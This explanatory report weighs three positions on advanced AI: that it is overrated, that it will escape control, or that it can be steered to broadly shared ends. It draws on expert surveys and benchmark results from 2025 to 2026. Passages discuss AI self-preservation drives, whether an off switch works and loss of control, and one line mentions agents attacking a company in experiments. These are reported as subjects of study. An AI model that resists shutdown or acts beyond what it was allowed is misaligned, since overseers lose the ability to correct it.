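# Whether advanced AI can be directed to widely shared goals, or is too weak or too uncontrollable

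## The three positions and the claims that separate them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a contract, writing a program or proving a theorem. The current argument is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in training and running them.

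Specialists disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, has put it below 1%. Field (2025) cites both figures in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* as the disagreement to explain.

Three positions take up most of the public debate. One holds that AI is overrated and will change much less than its makers promise. Another holds that AI will become so powerful that nobody can control it. According to the third, people can harness that power for goals that most of them would welcome. It is tempting to line these up from gloomy to cheerful, but they come apart more cleanly if one asks which of three claims each of them accepts:

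1. **Capability:** AI will become capable enough to change the world greatly.
2. **Steering:** people can steer AI that capable.
3. **Ends:** the people who steer it will direct it to broadly appealing ends.

An end is broadly appealing if people with different values and interests would each accept it as better than the alternative they face, even if it is nobody's favourite. People who hold the "overrated" position deny the capability claim. Those who hold the "uncontrollable" position accept that claim but deny that AI can be steered. People who think AI can be harnessed accept both claims and argue that broadly appealing ends are achievable, which is weaker than saying that anyone will achieve them.

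### How a model becomes an agent

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. Developers train the network on examples rather than writing its rules themselves. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. In the first stage, called pre-training, this is done with billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of a text. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones.

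Developers give the model its habits in post-training. They train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced high-scoring outputs and weakens whatever produced low-scoring ones. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Some of the largest recent gains came from training models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering.

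This history matters for the steering claim because developers never write a goal into the model that an inspector could later look up. They reward behaviour, test the result and repeat, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the models' inner workings as still poorly understood. Developers therefore have to find out whether a model aims at what they wanted.

On its own, a trained model turns an input into an output and stops. Developers can make it into an agent, a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal without step-by-step instruction, by adding software called scaffolding. Suppose a user asks for a train ticket under a certain price. The scaffolding passes the goal to the model, the model generates a request for a web search, the scaffolding runs the search and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as done. An agent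 may buy the wrong ticket before anyone checks, so people have less chance to prevent harm than they do with a chatbot, whose answer they read before acting on it.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Superintelligence means AI that does far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, but writers use the term so loosely that any survey result about it depends on the definition. Field gave respondents a demanding one, AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

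The capability claim does not require superintelligence. AI could transform an economy while remaining what researchers call "jagged", excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. So the sceptic is sometimes discussing the products of the next few years while the pessimist is discussing a system that nobody has yet built.

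"Alignment" causes more confusion because it has two definitions. In the narrow sense, which this report uses from here on, it means the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. Field's glossary uses a wider definition, in which an aligned system reliably pursues human values and interests. If a government orders an AI system to identify the government's critics and the system does so faithfully, it is aligned in the narrow sense but badly misaligned in the wide one. The wide definition makes the ends claim part of the steering claim, so anyone who switches between the two definitions can seem to have shown that AI will benefit everyone when they have shown only that it will do what its developers or users intend.

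"Steerable" is a safer word for a system that reliably does what the people in charge intend and accepts correction when they change their minds. The extreme opposite is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

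### The fourth outcome

Steering is a relation between a system and whoever is in charge of it. The definition doesn't specify who that is or what they want, so it allows for an outcome that none of the three positions covers.

| Capability | Steering | Ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Does not arise | Does not arise | AI turns out overrated |
| True | False | Does not arise | AI escapes control |
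| True | True | True | People harness AI for ends most of them accept |
| True | True | False | AI is strong and obedient, and serves ends few people share |

One coherent case is enough to show that the last row is consistent. In this hypothetical case, a ruling party has AI that plans better than any human staff, carries out every order as the leadership means it and accepts every correction. The leadership orders it to make the party impossible to remove. The case contains no contradiction, and improving the steering would not help the people outside the leadership and might well make things worse for them.

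In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) reaches a similar view by a different argument. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a machine ever goes rogue. In his view, many people find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also argues that much well-meant alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer. This follows if being able to steer a powerful system makes it more useful to everyone who wants to use it, including those who want to do harm.

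Even when people have good intentions and an AI system follows their instructions, it could produce a result they would have rejected had they foreseen it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with a comparable case, Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen-bomb test of 1954. The bomb went off when and where its operators wanted, but its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people.

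### Where the third position gets its wording

The phrase "broadly appealing" comes from *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In it he writes of steering the outcomes of AI toward a world that is "secure, open, and broadly appealing". He had already written about better trade-offs among security, openness and privacy, and about aligning seemingly opposed interests, in the introduction to the same essay series, *AI Prospects*, last updated in June 2025. The exact adjectives don't deserve much weight, because Drexler says that Claude, a language model, picked out and summarised the core of the twenty-seven earlier articles for the 2026 essay, while he directed the revisions and edited the result.

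His claim is conditional. He assumes that things go well and works backwards to what would have to be true, and he says that he is not predicting. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* he regards as misguided the argument that, since superintelligence may be impossible to control, nobody can assume that powerful AI will help with our problems. That argument uses a possibility to rule out a whole class of plans, including plans that would be worth having ready if steering turns out to work.

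That seems right, but the claim is only that a good outcome is possible, which makes it hard to refute and also means it gives little comfort. Evidence that powerful people often choose badly would not count against it. Drexler lists human misuse among the remaining risks, along with several technical ones, and calls them all problems of engineering and governance. His framework therefore allows for the fourth outcome, which he hopes to avoid.

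He is much more definite about steering, and he bases that claim on a design in which people choose the plans and AI systems with bounded roles divide up the work of large undertakings. One reply, *ai optimization not options or optimism*, traces the disagreement to the difference between control and alignment. People can confidently control a narrow system, which looks like a tool. The more general the system becomes, the more they have to treat it as an agent whose behaviour they are trying to influence. If that is correct, whether powerful AI can be steered could depend on how it is built.

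### Field's survey: tools and agents

Field's survey offers evidence on whether experts divide along these lines. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, about one in ten. Field had used Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned the nine most common into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first column of figures below gives the share who agreed, and the next three give average ratings. The last column, which is not Field's, matches each statement to the claim it bears on.

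| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | Capability |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | Capability |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | Steering |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | Steering |
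| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | Steering |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | Unclear |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | Unclear |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | None |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | None |

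Field finds two worldviews in the answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that an off switch will always work, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The first group also tends to want AGI built sooner than the second does.

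The two worldviews, though, are groups of beliefs rather than groups of people. Field selected the statements with the strongest correlations and linked any two that correlated at 0.25 or more, which is a modest threshold. Field did not sort respondents into camps, and some respondents hold beliefs from both worldviews. If 43% think the risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, then at least 20% must think both, assuming that the same people answered both questions.

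The survey also includes very few safety researchers. The paper gives their share as 9.3%, which matches eight people out of 86 but no whole number of people out of 111. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people. Many of the safety researchers came through the same Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. The gap on the off switch (1.29 against 2.93 for academics) is still large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences don't support strong conclusions.

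The abstract misstates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. It says that only 21% "had heard of" the idea. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and a table shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. These two figures are compatible and leave about 16% who knew a little, so at least 37% had done more than hear of the idea.

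The slip matters because Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the causation could run in either direction. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to read, but their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation, though with only 87 people left by that stage, or about 22 per text, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

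The last column of the table points to a different sort of gap, because none of the statements is about whose purposes AI will serve. A respondent who expected strong, obedient AI in the hands of a few companies could say so only in the free-text box, where one person named "evil corporations" as a more pressing danger than evil AI.

### What a larger sample worries about

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, left the question open. They surveyed authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, with a response rate of 7.6%. Asked for the one thing that most worried them, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control. Malicious use came to 10.6%, misuse to 9.9%, concentration of power to 3.9%, inequality to 3.8% and the profit motive to 3.2%. (One answer could fall under as many as three headings, so the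 shares do not add up neatly.)

Many of these worries are about the ends claim. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret them as a sign that researchers see AI more as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, than as potential superintelligence. That may be right, but 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the term was left undefined, and fear of what criminals or armies will do with AI is at least as reasonable if the AI is very capable. Respondents also named only their single greatest worry for this question, so their answers don't show how likely they think the other dangers are. The answers do show that the debate over whether AI is "overrated" or "uncontrollable" leaves out much of what bothers people in the field.

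### People who fit the scheme badly

Some people say both that AI is overrated and that it is easy to control. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models lack the reasoning ability to synthesise new knowledge and have no motivations or objectives of their own. The combination is common among public optimists too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, since revised to cover interviews up to March 2026) used a set of language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from hundreds of episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists about existential risk relied on two different arguments: that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, and that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed, not evolved.

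The first thought denies capability and the second affirms steering. They are consistent, but evidence bears on them separately, and a run of impressive new models would undermine the first while leaving the second where it was. It helps to treat the scheme as a chain of conditional probabilities instead of a set of boxes:

P(AI escapes control) = P(capable) × P(not steerable, if capable)

In an invented example, someone thinks AI has a 30% chance of becoming highly capable, a 90% chance of being steerable if it does, and equal chances of serving good or bad ends if it is steerable. These estimates imply a 70% chance that AI is overrated, a 3% chance that it escapes control, a 13.5% chance that people harness it well, and a 13.5% chance that it serves ends few people share. This person can consistently worry little about AI escaping control, but ought to be more than four times as worried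 about it serving ends few people share.

LeCun is harder to place. In the argument that Koçak and colleagues reconstruct, he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them. That puts him nearer to the people who think AI can be harnessed than to the sceptics about capability, although his very low estimate of the danger resembles theirs. Yampolskiy, whom they set against him, maintains that nobody can permanently guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. One could agree and still think that people could steer such a system well enough, for long enough, to make the attempt worthwhile. The claim that AI can be steered therefore needs to specify how reliable the steering has to be.

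Across the whole existential-risk debate, Koçak and colleagues traced two-thirds of the underlying disagreements to forecasts and beliefs about causes, and only 11% to values. They studied podcast guests, who are not a sample of experts, and used language models to classify the disagreements. The small share for values is unsurprising on this topic because hardly anyone defends extinction. Koçak and colleagues also compare the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether a change that benefits people on average is good enough if it harms some of them badly. Disputes about which goals to pursue probably involve more disagreements about values like this last one, which better forecasts will not settle.

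The scheme fits worst when nobody directs the overall outcome. Another of Field's respondents feared structural harms that accumulate slowly, such as fake news, growing inequality and military confrontation driven by autonomous weapons. Fairly weak AI could cause these harms, so they do not depend on the capability claim. Each system might also do exactly what its owner wants while the systems together produce a result that no owner chose. The ends claim has to cover such results as well as intended ones.

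## Whether AI's abilities are overrated

The claim about AI's abilities is the easiest of the three to check, because companies release new models every few months and outsiders test them. People who think AI is overrated rely on four arguments: that language models lack something general intelligence needs, that test scores do not measure useful ability, that nobody can depend on a system that succeeds half the time, and that "superintelligence" is a confused idea. A new result can refute one of these arguments without affecting the others.

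### LeCun's formula and Marcus's tools

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model produces an answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment has some chance of taking the answer off course.
2. An answer that has gone off course does not recover.
3. So the chance that an answer is right shrinks exponentially as it gets longer.

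In talks from 2023 he wrote this as a formula, where *e* is the chance of a fatal slip at each fragment and *n* is the number of fragments:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes one error per thousand fragments, an answer of 1,000 fragments is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 5,000 fragments less than 1% of the time. LeCun also argues that text captures too little of the physical world for a model trained mainly on text to understand that world and plan in it. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* that he still considered large language models (LLMs) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

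The arithmetic is right, but *e* need not stay fixed as models improve, and the second premise no longer holds in general. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, so it can recover from many mistakes. The argument's prediction that long tasks would stay out of reach has failed wherever an agent can check its own work. The argument still has some merit where an agent gets no sign of its mistake, such as when it makes a false statement of fact halfway through a long report.

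In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably came from adding symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, rather than from enlarging the models. He takes this as support for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs.

Marcus may well be right that some of the gains came from adding tools. But the capability claim is about what AI systems can do, and a model that finishes a job with the help of a code interpreter has still finished it. His point matters more for forecasts, because gains from adding tools could stop once the tools are in place. On at least one test, though, scores rose steeply even though the model had no tools.

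### What the test scores show

One argument against benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, is that a model could score very well and still be of limited use. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train their models on similar tasks, but most paid work has no answer key. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) listed a similar mistake among seven common errors in predicting AI. He argued that people judge one another's general competence from a single performance, and that this habit misleads them when they apply it to machines.

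ARC Prize, a foundation, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. It reports top scores only on hidden tasks, so that a model is less likely to succeed by having seen the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the second version of the test was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. The third version consists of small turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

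| Test | Around release | Later | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | single digits (March 2025) | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | | | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra |

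The starting figures for both ARC tests come from ARC Prize, as does Opus 5's score (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). Google published the Gemini score.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness (the scaffolding around a model) and 99.9% in the provider's harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in the standard harness the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the provider's harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies, so 62.7% is the fair score to compare with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%.

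OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning and older moves. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but ARC Prize's two results for Astra support it. Even with its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, far above its best score in the standard one.

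Sceptics are right that a score depends on choices that have little to do with the model, but in this case the standard test understated what the model could do as people use it. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% happened in a harness without tools, so the tools that Marcus credits cannot explain it.

ARC Prize, which designs AI tests, expected before launching the games that even an AI that could solve them would need far more trial and error than a person. About six months later, Astra, running in its provider's harness, took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world.

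The first and last FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports that a correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the top tier from 50 problems to 43. But the errors can't account for much of the change in scores. Even if two-fifths of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60%, while the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

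Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, are weak evidence for either side because the test had flaws that pushed scores in both directions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those problems (about 82, or one in six of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores.

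A model that scores well on set problems may still be unable to produce new mathematics. In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype") that the summer's celebrated mathematical results were less original than they looked and that its AI hacking incidents came down to poor security. Their argument about mathematics has since become harder to defend. On 26 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people mainly still need to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann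 Hypothesis. Mowshowitz is a commentator passing on news, and a claim this large needs that confirmation. If the proof holds up, it would be very hard to maintain that language models only recombine what they have read.

### Success half the time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to make test results understandable to people outside the field. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers time skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50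 minutes. The figure describes how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much faster or slower.

METR put the same model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work (LeCun's formula, with minutes in place of fragments), the 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half, or a third of the 50% horizon. The measured value is about an eleventh of the 50% horizon. So the model also failed a fair number of short tasks, and length is only part of what makes a task hard for it.

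Marcus objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar, that there are no data at 95% or 99%, and that the chart covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people. He also says METR's tasks are easier than real ones because a computer can mark all of them, none involves other agents, and few have a penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges all of these differences.

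Both critics accept that the 80% horizon has risen at about the same rate as the 50% one, so at this level the reliability objection implies only a delay in capability. If horizons double every four months and the gap stays at a factor of eleven, a model would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about fourteen months after an earlier one reached 50%. The objection is stronger for jobs that need 99.9% success, where nobody has measured the delay.

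How much reliability matters also depends on how hard it is to check the work. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, seven attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time, and a person who can recognise a correct answer instantly can pick it out. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model often fails the same task in the same way. A formal proof is easy to check, and so is a break-in to a computer system, which either works or doesn't. Legal advice is hard to check, so a 50% success rate there may be worth very little, because the client has to pay someone competent to go over everything.

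Factual recall remains weak by one measure. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the top score in November on a test of knowledge and false answers was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100.

### Why the latest horizons are unstable

The longest time-horizon estimates are also the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the uncertainty to METR having few very long tasks, often guessing how long they would take a person instead of timing someone, and the model solving nearly all of them. Locating the point where a model's success rate falls to 50% requires failures as well as successes. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it could report only "at least 16 hours",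 and it called estimates beyond that length unreliable.

Cotra, who works at METR, still thought the direction was clear. In January she had forecast that the leading model's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. A tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look the same on METR's chart. As a result, the chart overstates some of the early progress and understates the later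 progress.

### Tasks from real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

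This is the best evidence for the sceptical view of benchmarks. The largest gains have come in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can rely on automatic checks. A separate METR finding, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, has a similar caveat. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the finding rests on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement.

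OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough measure of the gap. It estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By the 50% standard, their horizon on real work was at most a few hours, whereas METR estimated at least 16 hours for a different company's model half a year earlier. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that a person can still need to correct work substantially even when it looks finished.

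In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply.

Naam is right about the level of ability, and the same data show it growing fast. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of real work they could handle at that modest success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. That is slower than METR's four-month doubling time, but at that pace a few hours would become more than a week of full-time work in about three years. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own product,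 and seven months of data is a short basis for a three-year projection.

### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

The fourth argument doesn't depend on test results. Its best-known version is *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence is made up of many abilities and can't be measured on one scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. For example, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a squirrel by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He adds that every design involves trade-offs, so no single system will be better than people at everything. He also sees no reason to suppose that intelligence can grow without limit.

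*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, offers a baseball analogy in reply. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every professional is better at it than the post's author because every professional is better at each skill.

In mathematical terms, Kelly has shown that intelligence is only partially ordered. If A is at least as good as B at every ability and better at one, A ranks above B. If each is better at something, as with the squirrel and the parrot, neither ranks above the other. Superintelligence is close to the first case, because it is defined as outperforming people at "nearly all" intellectual work. "Nearly all" is vague, but that does not make the concept incoherent. The rest of Kelly's list can be true without affecting the definition, which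 requires a system to outperform people but does not require it to be without limits.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is an empirical prediction, and it has held up poorly. Trade-offs constrain a designer with a fixed budget, but a data centre isn't limited to the 20 or so watts that a human brain runs on. Kelly compared general-purpose thinking to a Swiss army knife, passable at many things and very good at none, but one general-purpose model holds the September records for both the puzzle games and the mathematics.

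Kelly makes a stronger case against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people owe their power mostly to technology, not to changes in their brains. On this view, a system could outperform people on every test and still have little power. This is a good objection to assuming that a very intelligent system would be unstoppable. It does not refute the idea of superintelligence, though, and it implies that such a system's power would depend heavily on what people connect it to.

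People can also make the opposite mistake and treat doubts about general intelligence as a reason for calm. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book critical of the AI industry, complains that the greatest sceptics often argue over what counts as true "thinking". It proposes asking instead what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. A system that could only find and exploit flaws in software would not be general, but it could still shut down a hospital, whether or not it was conscious.

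### Newport, and predictions too vague to fail

In the autumn of 2026, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport claimed in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or even whether one is possible, that many key innovations are missing, and that making language models larger will not supply them. The companies reply that AI will help to find what is missing, which Newport dismisses as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

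Newport's first reason proves less than it seems to. Developers train models without designing their abilities, so they did not know in advance how to build a system that could solve FrontierMath's hardest problems either, but they trained one and found that it could. His point about missing innovations would be strong if he named them, but he doesn't, and he gives no date. He also describes superintelligent systems as "much too capable for us to control". This definition rules out the steering claim from the start, because an AI that was better than everyone at everything and did as it was told would not count as superintelligent.

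Newport still thinks people have reason to worry. He thinks OpenAI was negligent in its summer experiments, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he expects companies to cause more harm of that sort by pursuing a goal he believes they cannot reach.

Brooks wrote in 2017 that once people imagine a future technology without limits, nothing said about it can be refuted. He was criticising believers in AI, but the claim that something is many innovations away can't be refuted either if nobody says how many. His own estimate, that AGI was "far, far further away" than many pundits thought, gives no date.

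Some of the sceptics' specific claims have fared badly. Kelly wrote that AI was not becoming twice as smart every three years, or even every ten, and asked for evidence of any regular doubling. The time horizon is not a measure of "smartness", but it has since doubled several times faster than once every three years. Other specific claims still stand. Marcus's sixteen-hour objection included a test in which an AI would watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. A developer could accept that kind of challenge, and METR's failed attempts to get a useful evaluation out of a model suggest others.

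The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from people with a good forecasting record. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert, too, is substantially underestimating progress. Yet in the institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

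The two findings are consistent if experts underestimate how soon AI will reach high benchmark scores but are right that an AI with high scores is still far from able to do every job. Their record on benchmarks is a reason to move their 2050 forecast earlier, but we can't tell by how much, because the forecasts that went wrong were about tests, and the 2050 date also depends on work that nobody can yet score.

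## Whether capable AI will change much outside the laboratory

Someone can accept that AI now solves very hard test problems and still call it overrated, because a model's abilities are distinct from its effects on the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. That September, in their newsletter of the same name, they corrected the common misreading that their forecast depends on AI ceasing to improve. They expect slow change even if AI improves quickly, because people and institutions have to do most of the work that follows those improvements.

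Calling them sceptics is therefore a little misleading. They compare AI with electricity, and they consider their expectations for its effects on work fairly aggressive by economists' standards. A change as large as electrification would satisfy the capability claim. Their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is over how fast change will come and whether a better model can remove the obstacles that hold back a good one.

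They also advise readers not to change their minds about the argument when a new model disappoints or impresses. This advice is consistent, but it leaves data on adoption and output as the main evidence that could count against the argument.

### From invention to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference talk, divides the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages. The first two are invention and innovation, and the last two make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use.

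| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Turning an able model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

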